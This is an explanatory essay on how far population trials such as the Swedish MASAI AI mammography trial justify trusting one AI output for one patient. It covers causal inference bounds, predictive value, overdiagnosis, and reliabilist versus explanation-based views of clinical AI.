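# Trusting one AI output for one patient when the evidence comes from population trials

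## What a trial shows about a tool and what it leaves open about one output

Breast-screening programmes invite women who feel well to have a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, so that doctors can find cancers while they are small. Many Swedish regions have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) to this work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Software analyses each image, and the radiologists who read the images see its result. Suppose the software has flagged the mammogram of a woman who has no lump or pain. A radiologist must decide whether to call her back, and knows that a large randomised trial found more cancers with this software than without it. The trial is good evidence about the software, but it is much less clear how far it supports this one flag.

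An *output* is what the tool returns about one patient, which can be a *flag* (disease suspected), an all-clear, or a risk score. To *recall* a woman is to call her back for further assessment. A *dismissal* is a decision to take no further action because the tool gave an all-clear or a clinician rejected its flag.

*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom screening flags, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag. Both depend on whether a woman has cancer, which nobody knows at the time of screening. The radiologist has to judge that from the result, and so needs the *predictive value*, the share of flags (or of all-clears) that prove correct within a stated group. Where a tool gives a risk in per cent, *calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates within a group. In a well-calibrated tool, about twenty of a thousand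 women with a predicted risk of 2% should turn out to have cancer. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The *average effect* of a tool is the difference in outcome rates between the trial patients handled with it and those handled without it.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is, to its investigators' knowledge, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either the usual double reading, in which two radiologists look at every examination, or AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the AI-supported reading in detail in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading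 versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

In the AI arm, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so the software never recalled or cleared anyone on its own. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist looked at these marks only after reading the image without them. The radiologists could see every score and had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

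The ten-level scale ranks women without attaching a risk to any of them, so a score of 10 is not a probability. Lång and colleagues call the scale "calibrated", but they mean that it places roughly a tenth of examinations at each level, which is different from calibration as defined above.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers found afterwards.

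| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Predictive value of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |

The detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and had only seven more false positives.

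The percentages in the table follow from the counts. In the AI arm, 338 + 82 = 420 women were eventually diagnosed with cancer, and 338 of 420 is 80.5%. The specificity of 98.5% applies to more than 52,000 women without cancer, so the remaining 1.5% come to 772 women, over twice as many as the 338 with a detected cancer. About seven in ten recalls were therefore of women without cancer, even though the procedure correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have it.

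The primary outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they could, since the confidence interval stops at 1.18. They did not show a decrease. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and there were 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without, but the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* accordingly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), though about two thirds of that rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening and only a third from the drop in interval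 cancers.

So the case for the tool is strong on average and in this setting, which was limited to one country, one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). But a larger trial in more places would still measure the average effect of a whole workflow. It would leave three questions open about the woman with the flag: how using the tool affects her, whether the flag is correct, and what should be done if it is.

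### From the average effect to the effect on this patient

On average, AI-supported reading helped the women who had it, but the trial cannot show whether it helped any particular woman. The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between what happens to her with it and what would have happened to her without it. Each woman in MASAI was in only one arm, so one of these two outcomes is missing for every woman. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same person the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average effect over a population instead, by comparing different people.

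Something about individuals does survive the averaging. Imagine that we could screen every woman both ways. Per 1,000 women, let *a* be the number whose cancer both procedures find, *g* (for gain) the number whose cancer only AI-supported reading finds, and *l* (for loss) the number whose cancer only double reading finds. MASAI's two detection rates then give two equations:

*a* + *g* = 6.4 and *a* + *l* = 5.0

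Subtracting one equation from the other gives *g* − *l* = 1.4. The trial fixes only this net gain. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so *a* can be anywhere between 0 and 5.0, and *g* and *l* change with it.

| Found either way (*a*) | Found only with AI (*g*) | Found only by double reading (*l*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
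| 0 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Every row would have produced the same trial result. In the top row, no woman loses a detection by the switch to AI. In the bottom row, 5.0 women in every 1,000 lose a detection that double reading would have given them, and the average improves only because 6.4 others gain one. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove the general result. If *p* is the rate of an outcome with the treatment and *q* the rate without it, the share of people who have the outcome only because of the treatment is at least *p* − *q* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q* (the share who would not have the outcome without the treatment). With MASAI's rates, this share is 1.4 to 6.4 per 1,000, which puts the losses between 0 and 5.0. They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same two rates can narrow them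 without a further assumption. A bigger trial would shrink the confidence intervals around 6.4 and 5.0, but not the range between the top and bottom rows.

A woman in the AI arm whose cancer was found at screening might ask whether double reading would have missed it. By the same mathematics, the probability that it would have is at least 1.4/6.4, about 22%, and at most 100%.

If we assume that AI-supported reading never misses a cancer that double reading would have caught, each of these ranges narrows to a single value: the loss is zero, the gain is exactly 1.4 per 1,000, and the 22% is exact. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. People who read "29% more cancers found" as "nobody is worse off" are making it, usually without noticing.

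It is hard to believe that AI-supported reading in MASAI missed no cancer that standard double reading would have found. More than nine in ten examinations in the AI arm had one reader instead of two, and Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. Hernström and colleagues also explain that they deliberately showed radiologists the scores so that low scores would make them less inclined to recall. That should spare some healthy women a recall, but it also makes recall less likely for a woman whose cancer gets a low score. The trial data offer weak evidence of such misses, as the AI arm had 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that is sometimes subtle on a mammogram, against 40 in the control arm. If that difference were real, at least 0.17 women per 1,000 would have lost the detection of a lobular cancer. It may well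 be chance, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23.

The bottom row of the table is also far-fetched. It assumes that the two procedures never find the same cancer, although the same sixteen radiologists worked in both arms and some tumours are plain to see. The true loss is probably above zero and well below 5.0, but that judgement relies on outside knowledge about radiology and can't be derived from the trial's rates.

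One could read each mammogram both with and without AI. Holland allows this kind of solution if nothing else changes between the two conditions, as when someone flicks a light switch off and on in the same room. A stored image does stay the same, and Hernström and colleagues mention two studies with a paired design, in Sweden and Hungary, which found 4 to 5% more cancers with AI. In MASAI, however, the control images never went through the software. Pairing also helps only with detection. Once a biopsy has confirmed a cancer, doctors treat it, so nobody can see what would have happened to the same woman if the cancer had gone unnoticed.

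### From a workflow's success to the truth of one output

Even if the average effect held for every woman alike, the flag on this mammogram could still be wrong, and the 29% doesn't measure how likely that is. It compares the number of cancers found in two groups of screened women and doesn't take flags into account. With the same 338 and 262 cancers, the rise in detection would be 29% however many women the AI arm had recalled. But with 400 recalls, 85% of recalled women would have had cancer, and with 3,380 recalls, 10% would have.

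MASAI randomised women to a workflow, of which the software's output was one part. The workflow also included the choice between one reader and two, the marks on the image, the radiologists' knowledge of the scores, and the instruction about the top 1%. The software's flags may have played no part in finding some of the 338 cancers. In the AI arm, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were for symptoms that the women themselves had reported, and 342 women had ordinary double reading because the software had failed to process their images. AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial, although the software version was the same. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learnt to work with the tool and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the change, but if they are right, part of the effect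 depends on how radiologists use the tool.

To find out how often a flag is correct, one has to count the cancers among the flagged women in the AI arm. According to Springer Medicine's account of the interim analysis, screening found 72.3 cancers per 1,000 women with a score of 10, or one in 14. Among women with the highest 1% of scores, it found 277.6 per 1,000, more than one in four. Radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women in that top 1%, and 136 of the 189 they recalled (72%) had cancer.

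So a woman flagged by the AI may have a 7% or a 72% chance of cancer, depending on what counts as a flag and whether a radiologist has already agreed with it. Choosing the right group for a given patient is the reference class problem. These figures count only cancers that screening confirmed. A cancer in a flagged woman who wasn't recalled is missing from them until it is diagnosed, so the 7% and 28% are, strictly speaking, lower limits. The figures also come from one arm of the trial and have no comparison group, so the randomisation that makes the 29% trustworthy doesn't make them more reliable.

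### What the interval cancer rate tells a woman who was not recalled

Most women are not recalled, and for them the interval cancer rate is the nearest thing to an error rate. In the AI arm, 51,933 women were not recalled. If all 82 interval cancers arose among them (a few may have arisen in women whom doctors recalled and then cleared), the rate was 1.6 per 1,000, or about one woman in 630. In the control arm, the rate was about one in 560.

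Of the women sent home, 99.8% had no breast cancer diagnosed in the interval. But cancer is rare among screened women, so sending everyone home without reading any images would have been right for 99.2% of them. The useful comparison is with the risk before the image was read, which was about 7.9 per 1,000 women in the AI arm, counting cancers found at screening and in the interval. A woman who resembles the average participant and hears nothing more after her screening can therefore take her risk of a diagnosis before the next round to have fallen from roughly 8 in 1,000 to under 2.

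Her remaining risk is broader than the chance that someone overlooked her cancer, because some interval cancers grow after the screening and others are present but don't show on the image. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found no abnormality in 82 cases, even in retrospect, and classed the other 37, or 31%, as potentially missed. If the same share held in Sweden, about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI arm would count as potentially missed.

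The interval cancer rate measures how well the whole workflow cleared women, with at least one radiologist looking at every image, so it can't show how reliable the software's low scores are or justify letting the software clear women by itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports separate evidence on the scores from a retrospective cohort. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers, which radiologists had also missed, therefore scored below 10. A low score is still some evidence against cancer, since well over half of all examinations get one, a larger share than among examinations with cancer. But that evidence is weakest for the cancers that radiologists also miss, which a woman with an all-clear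 has most reason to worry about.

### From a true output to the right action

Suppose the flag is correct and a biopsy confirms that the woman has cancer. Even so, finding it may not have helped her. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman with one of these goes through the operation and the worry without any benefit. This is called overdiagnosis. The Fundamental Problem applies here too. Once doctors have treated a woman's cancer, nobody can know how it would have developed untreated, so no test can show whether she was overdiagnosed.

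In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening than double reading did. If all of these would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. The gap of 65 is rough because both differences have sampling error, but it suggests that most of the extra cancers would have come to light at a later screening round, later still, or never. If they would have appeared later, AI led to earlier detection, which may matter a great deal for treatment. If they would never have appeared, detecting them did harm. The trial's sensitivity figure cannot separate the two cases, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success.

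The types of cancer give some guidance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues stress that there was no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis, and the European expert panel takes the small, node-negative invasive tumours as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". The panel's conclusion seems too quick, because the largest rise among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade (100 against 67), and one would expect a small tumour without spread both from a cancer caught early and from one that would never have progressed.

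Fewer deaths, or fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds, would settle the question. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed all three of the trial's published analyses and notes that none of them had breast-cancer mortality or overdiagnosis as an endpoint, so the effect of AI-supported reading on both is unknown. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that mortality takes a long time to evaluate, so researchers use the interval cancer rate as a surrogate.

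Values also affect the decision, most of all before anyone knows whether the flag is true. The *decision threshold* is the probability of disease above which acting is better than not acting, and it depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If missing a cancer is *k* times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, recall is better when the probability of cancer exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). Someone who sets *k* at 9 has a threshold of 10%. Going by the score alone, that person would recall a woman in the top 1%, whose probability of cancer is about 28%, but not a woman known only to have a score of 10, whose probability is about 7%. Someone who sets *k* at 19 has a threshold of 5% and would recall both. These two people can agree on every number in the trial and still disagree about whether to recall the second woman, who may have her own *k*.

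There are three main views on what justifies acting on a single output despite these gaps. On the validation view, proven safety and reliability are enough. On the explanation view, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the tool produced this output for this patient. On the third view, the clinician must make her own judgment about the patient, using the output as one piece of evidence among several. Much of the dispute depends on four questions: which group's error rate applies to the patient, how much the outputs of equally accurate models differ for that patient, whether explanations reveal when an output is wrong, and whether patients do better or worse when clinicians override the tool.

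## The view that a proven track record is enough

On the validation view, the radiologist may use the software's flag because the software has passed its tests, and she doesn't need to be told why it marked this particular mammogram. Holm (2023), who rejects this view in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes it as the claim that a clinician is justified in using a device's output in decision-making once the device has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. He is discussing opaque or "black box" systems, which are so complex that no human can follow how they get from an input, such as an image, to an output. Much depends on whether "using" the output means treating it as evidence or simply doing what it suggests.

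### Why its defenders put accuracy first

The first argument for this view is that a less accurate tool would harm some patients. If an opaque model finds more cancers than one that doctors can follow, choosing the second model for its explanations leaves some women's cancers undetected. The philosopher London adds, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that clinicians routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which predict from statistics. London thinks a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return for the lost accuracy.

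His main argument, from 2019, is that medicine has always accepted treatments it can't explain when there is evidence that they work. We expect experts to explain their decisions, and structural engineers can because they know what keeps a bridge standing, but doctors seldom have that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

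Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another plausible theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants, which harmed patients. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most are based on a theory about the disease.

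Clinicians can't always explain their decisions either. When patients are older or sicker than the people in the trials, doctors adjust for this using judgement they may be unable to put into words, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be their actual reasons. Doctors are also harder to test than software.

The argument comes with conditions. Regulators should restrict each tool to the tasks at which testing has shown it to be accurate, much as a drug's label lists its approved uses. Developers should test it on several populations and then in a prospective trial against current care, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. By this standard, the MASAI trial validated the software only for use with a radiologist.

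In a well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics conclude that doctors need to see how a model works. Defenders of the track-record view reply that the network was right about who dies under current care, and that nobody had validated it to predict who would die without that care. That seems correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed the mix-up without looking at what the model had learnt.

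Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in a 2021 paper that Holm quotes, ask for "thorough and rigorous validation of these systems" in as many different populations as possible. They want developers to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't bear a disproportionate share of the harm. They think this evidence should justify the use of a single output, rather than a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, reporting on a talk by Ghassemi, does recommend explanations for auditing and monitoring a system to catch its flaws. On this view, explanations help developers check the tool, but clinicians don't need them to check its outputs. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer criticisms of this kind in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

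### From a reliable process to a justified output

None of this yet explains how a fact about a tool's general record can justify a belief about one patient. Reliabilism offers a link. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out its best-known version in 1979, and applied to a clinical tool it runs as follows:

1. A process is reliable if it usually yields true beliefs in the conditions in which people use it.
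2. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works.
3. Tests have shown that this tool, used in this way, is a reliable process.
4. The tool has returned a result for this patient, and the clinician believes the result because the tool returned it.
5. So the clinician's belief about this patient is justified.

A trial can support step 3. Step 2 is the philosophical part, and it is plausible in everyday cases. Someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. A justified belief may still be false. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, reliabilism counts all 100 beliefs based on its outputs as justified, including the five false ones.

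Breast screening raises a problem for step 1. Suppose each recall in MASAI's AI arm counts as a belief that the woman has cancer, and each decision not to recall as a belief that she doesn't. The 772 false positives and 82 interval cancers are then 854 false beliefs about 53,043 women, so the process was right 98.4% of the time. But as noted earlier, sending every woman home would have been right 99.2% of the time. If reliability is just the share of beliefs that are true, sending every woman home, which finds no cancers, is more reliable than the screening that did well in the trial.

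The overall figure also combines two kinds of decision that differ in accuracy. Fewer than one recall in three led to a cancer diagnosis, so a process that is right 98.4% of the time is usually wrong when its output is "cancer". A reliabilist could reply that a recall expresses only the belief that the woman's risk is high enough to justify a closer look. Or the reliabilist could count recalls and all-clears as separate processes, but this raises the problem of which process type to count, which is closely related to the reference class problem. Either way, "the tool is reliable" is too vague to take us from step 3 to step 5, because we need to know which belief the tool is supposed to justify and how often beliefs of that kind are true.

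### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply reliabilism to medical AI. They build on computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek had developed for computer simulations. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) quotes its 2018 formulation: if someone's belief results from a reliable simulation, that belief is justified. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting that a given dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even though none of them can follow its calculations.

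They adopt four signs of reliability from the earlier work. The first is verification and validation, which compares a program's results with known solutions and with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor simplification. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the fourth is expert knowledge, the judgement of the specialists who assess the system. A trial such as MASAI contributes most directly to the first.

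In their formal statement of the theory, they claim only that the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that happened to be right the first time. This comparison doesn't establish how reliable a tool must be before a doctor may trust it about cancer.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency can't justify trust in an algorithm the way a proven track record can. To make an algorithm transparent, developers usually add a second program that produces a heat map or a decision tree. But the doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program represents the first correctly. It could ignore relevant variables or group cases misleadingly, and its own workings may be just as opaque. A third program to explain the second would raise the same question, so they conclude that transparency leaves the problem unsolved.

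This argument counts against the idea that trust must begin with an explanation, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless as evidence. Reliabilists can hardly reject the second program for being opaque, since they hold that an opaque process can be reliable. Researchers could test heat maps as they test diagnostic software, by measuring how often doctors who see them catch an error. The paper's abstract says that more transparency is "not always necessary", but a later passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable and proposes it as a further indicator.

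Durán has since changed the theory. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) counts a belief in an output as justified if and only if a reliable system produced it, and the "system" includes the practices of the people who build, use and maintain the algorithm. The signs of reliability fall into three broad types: technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and scrutiny by the wider scientific community. Above all, Durán now writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity, meaning that a reliable tool would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have come up yet.

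One reason for the change is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time, and it stayed that accurate after they changed its architecture and retrained it. Durán argues that this accuracy doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, because nothing in the network connects facial features with what researchers know about crime. Another example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' best judgement, and Durán suggests that a system may be reliable in one place but not in another.

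Durán, the philosopher who has done most to develop computational reliabilism, doesn't think a track record is enough. His revision, which draws on several signs of reliability, makes the theory more believable but harder to apply. A radiologist can look up a trial's error rates, but Durán leaves open how much weight each sign should get and what to do when two of them conflict. Others have added to the list of signs. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes complementarity, which is roughly how much better a human and an AI do together than either does alone.

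The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single egregious error can destroy an algorithm's claim to be reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. An error that doesn't recur when the algorithm runs again under similar conditions may be "epistemic bad luck" and no reason to give up on the algorithm, whereas one that recurs probably means something is wrong with the system. This distinction is little help with a missed cancer, because image-reading software will normally give the same score to the same stored mammogram every time, so the mistake would count as systematic however rare such mistakes are.

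Durán relies partly on people to catch systematic errors. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug misuser because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Her physicians could have discovered this by checking her medical history. Durán accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, but thinks that a critical output like this one "warrants further scrutiny". That rule is sensible for flags, which are few, but the most dangerous mistakes in screening are among the all-clears, which numbered nearly 52,000 in MASAI's AI arm.

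### How far the drug analogy holds

Much of the validation view's appeal comes from its comparison with drugs. If randomised trials are good enough for a drug that nobody can explain, they seem good enough for software that nobody can explain. But a drug and an AI output differ in two ways that matter here.

If aspirin doesn't relieve a woman's headache, the drug has failed, but nobody has told her anything false about herself. When screening finds no sign of cancer, however, a woman will naturally take the all-clear to mean that she has none, which may be false. A drug trial can concentrate on whether patients do better with the drug than without it. For software, it also matters whether the outputs are true, and better outcomes don't establish that, as MASAI's many false positives show.

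Defenders can reply that a doctor who prescribes a drug does make a claim, that it will help this patient, and that this claim is often false even of good drugs. Or they can compare AI with diagnostic tests instead of drugs, since tests also produce results that can be wrong. Durán and Jongsma note that physicians use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for mistakes made with them. The comparison with tests is the better reply, but it changes what a developer has to prove, because a doctor who uses a test needs to know its predictive value among patients like hers, not only an average effect. She also knows what an MRI image depicts, even if she couldn't build the scanner, so she can often recognise an image spoilt by a patient's movement, whereas a score of 10 out of 10 gives her nothing comparable to inspect.

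The other difference is that a doctor can sometimes watch a drug work. If she prescribes a painkiller, she learns within hours whether it helps this patient, and she can stop it if it doesn't. The trial gave her a reason to try the drug, but the patient's own response soon matters more. Similarly, a woman recalled after a flag has further tests that usually settle whether she has cancer. But after an all-clear, the woman feels well whether or not the result is right, and a missed cancer may take months or years to appear.

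Defenders have a strong answer here, because doctors can't watch many of the treatments they prescribe work either. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer than in the control group, and more of them died. No doctor could have discovered this by observing one patient, since some people at high risk get lung cancer anyway. Similarly, a patient who takes a drug to prevent heart attacks and doesn't have one can't tell whether the drug is the reason. If trial evidence is enough for prescribing such drugs, then being unable to see an all-clear work in one patient is no objection to relying on it.

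The analogy therefore holds best for preventive drugs. But a careful doctor who prescribes one claims only that giving it to people like her patient does more good than harm, not that she knows it will help this patient.

### A right policy and a wrong application

Defenders of the validation view can say the same about AI. On this reply, the evidence justifies the *policy* of following the tool, not a belief about each patient. This gives up step 5 of the reliabilist argument, but it fits recalls well. A radiologist doesn't have to believe that a recalled woman has cancer, which would be false about seven times in ten, as long as recalling women like her is a good rule.

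A policy can be right while one application of it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with a suspected infection, and 100 of them have it. Doctors working alone would treat 70 of the 100, along with 90 patients who aren't infected. If they followed an AI tool, they would treat 90 of the 100 and again treat 90 who aren't infected. Of the tool's 820 all-clears, 810 would be right, or nearly 99%, and the other 10 would be for patients who have the infection.

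Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 patients take steroids, which can suppress a fever, and that the tool relies heavily on temperature. It clears all 20, but ten of them are infected, and it misses no other infections.

| Policy | Infections treated | Infections missed | Treated without infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide alone | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Always follow the tool | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Follow the tool, but treat everyone on steroids | 100 | 0 | 100 |

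Anna takes steroids and is one of the ten. If her doctor has no way of knowing that steroids make a difference, following the tool is his best policy. He sends Anna home, which turns out badly, but he has made no mistake in reasoning. If he does know how steroids affect the tool, the 99% is no longer much use for judging Anna's case, because half of the all-clears for patients like her are wrong. Always following the tool is still better than never following it, but he has other options. The policy in the bottom row treats ten more infections but also leads to ten more unnecessary treatments, which most people would think worthwhile if the infection is dangerous.

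A defender may object that making exceptions is also a policy and has to be tested. The bottom row looks good because the example supplies the numbers, whereas real doctors often have only a hunch that a patient is different. If London is right that doctors overrate their own judgement, "follow the tool unless you feel sure it is wrong" could do worse than "always follow the tool". Studies of overrides can help to show whether it does.

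*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* discusses this conflict between a doctor and an AI system as the "reconciliation problem". Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but the paper concludes that the theory can't yet resolve the problem. One reason may be that, as in Anna's case, the tool is more reliable over all 1,000 patients, while a doctor who understands the effect of steroids may be more reliable over the 20.

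A clinician may rely on the policy of following the tool if nothing she knows about the patient gives her good reason to expect it to do worse than usual, but not if she knows that the patient belongs to a group for which it often fails. For the many patients in between, she has a suspicion but no figures, and she can't decide what to do by appealing to the policy. Relying on the policy also limits what she can honestly tell patients. She can say that the clinic follows the tool because fewer infections go untreated that way, but that isn't an answer to a patient who asks, "Do I have the infection?"

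### Trusting a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma themselves call justified belief in a reliable output "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If it reports a raised risk, some physicians would give antibiotics at once as a precaution. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can trust the prediction completely and still disagree, because they have different thresholds for starting treatment.

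Patients' values also matter. If an algorithm ranks treatments by how long patients survive, its top choice may be one that a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering would refuse. Durán and Jongsma don't think explaining the algorithm would fix this, because the problem is a lack of choice rather than opacity. They propose that the system offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, for the physician to discuss with the patient. The physician must be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, but doesn't have to explain how the algorithm ranked them.

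Their position is therefore more modest than their defence of black boxes suggests. They allow a clinician to use a reliable output as a premise in deciding what to do, but say she should not follow it "blindly". Their position would not support a radiologist who recalled every woman the software flagged and gave the trial results as her only reason.

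## The view that acting on an output requires reasons about the case

Holm defends the explanation view, according to which a radiologist who can cite only the trial lacks a reason that concerns the individual woman she is assessing. Whether he is right depends on what counts as an explanation, because people who ask for one may want any of three things.

### Three things called an explanation

Suppose software advises against chemotherapy for a man with advanced cancer. *Model transparency* means his doctor can see how the software turns any patient's data into advice. An *output explanation* identifies which facts about this patient led to this advice, perhaps his age and a poor liver test. A *justification* gives reasons why forgoing chemotherapy is right for him, for instance that chemotherapy would give him only a few more weeks and he would rather be well enough to stay at home.

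The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin asks for model transparency, and wants developers in high-stakes fields to use models simple enough for people to follow. Holm asks for an explanation of the output. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, ask for a justification and argue that transparency and explanation seldom provide one. Durán and Jongsma don't think trusting an output requires any of the three, but they want physicians to be able to explain what a treatment would mean for the patient, which is a large part of a justification.

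A doctor can have one of these without the others. A scoring sheet that subtracts two points for being over 70 is completely transparent, but she can't learn from it why age should count against chemotherapy in a fit man of 75.

### Holm's answers to the critics

Most output explanations are *post hoc*, which means a second program produces them after the black box has produced its output. One objection is that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the output but not which features of that part did. If one corner of a lung image is red, the doctor has to guess whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its density or something irrelevant. People tend to confirm their own perceptions, so she will probably assume that the model responded to whatever she noticed. Holm replies that developers can add text naming the important features, and that the right level of detail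 depends on what the user needs.

The text helps only if it accurately describes how the program reached its output. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a program that identifies birds in photographs and a second program that writes reasons for each identification. For a western grebe, the reasons might be a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and red eyes. Those are real marks of the species, but there is no reason to think the first program used them. A medical text of this kind would hide the fact that the reasons Holm wants are still missing.

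Rudin raises the other objection, that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the model reaches its output. Holm compares them to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. That is false, yet the law helps explain why a sealed can may burst in a fire. A simplified model of a neural network might explain the network's outputs in the same way.

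The comparison is fair, but physicists rely on the gas law because they have tested it and know it fails at high pressures and low temperatures. Holm accepts that explanation programs still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models, so on his own account the explanations need a track record too.

### Why validation might not be enough

Holm points out that proponents of evidence-based medicine define it as combining the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values, so it favours the validation view less than its reputation for relying on trials might suggest. It also includes giving patients the information they need to choose. In shared decision-making, the clinician and the patient deliberate together using the same information.

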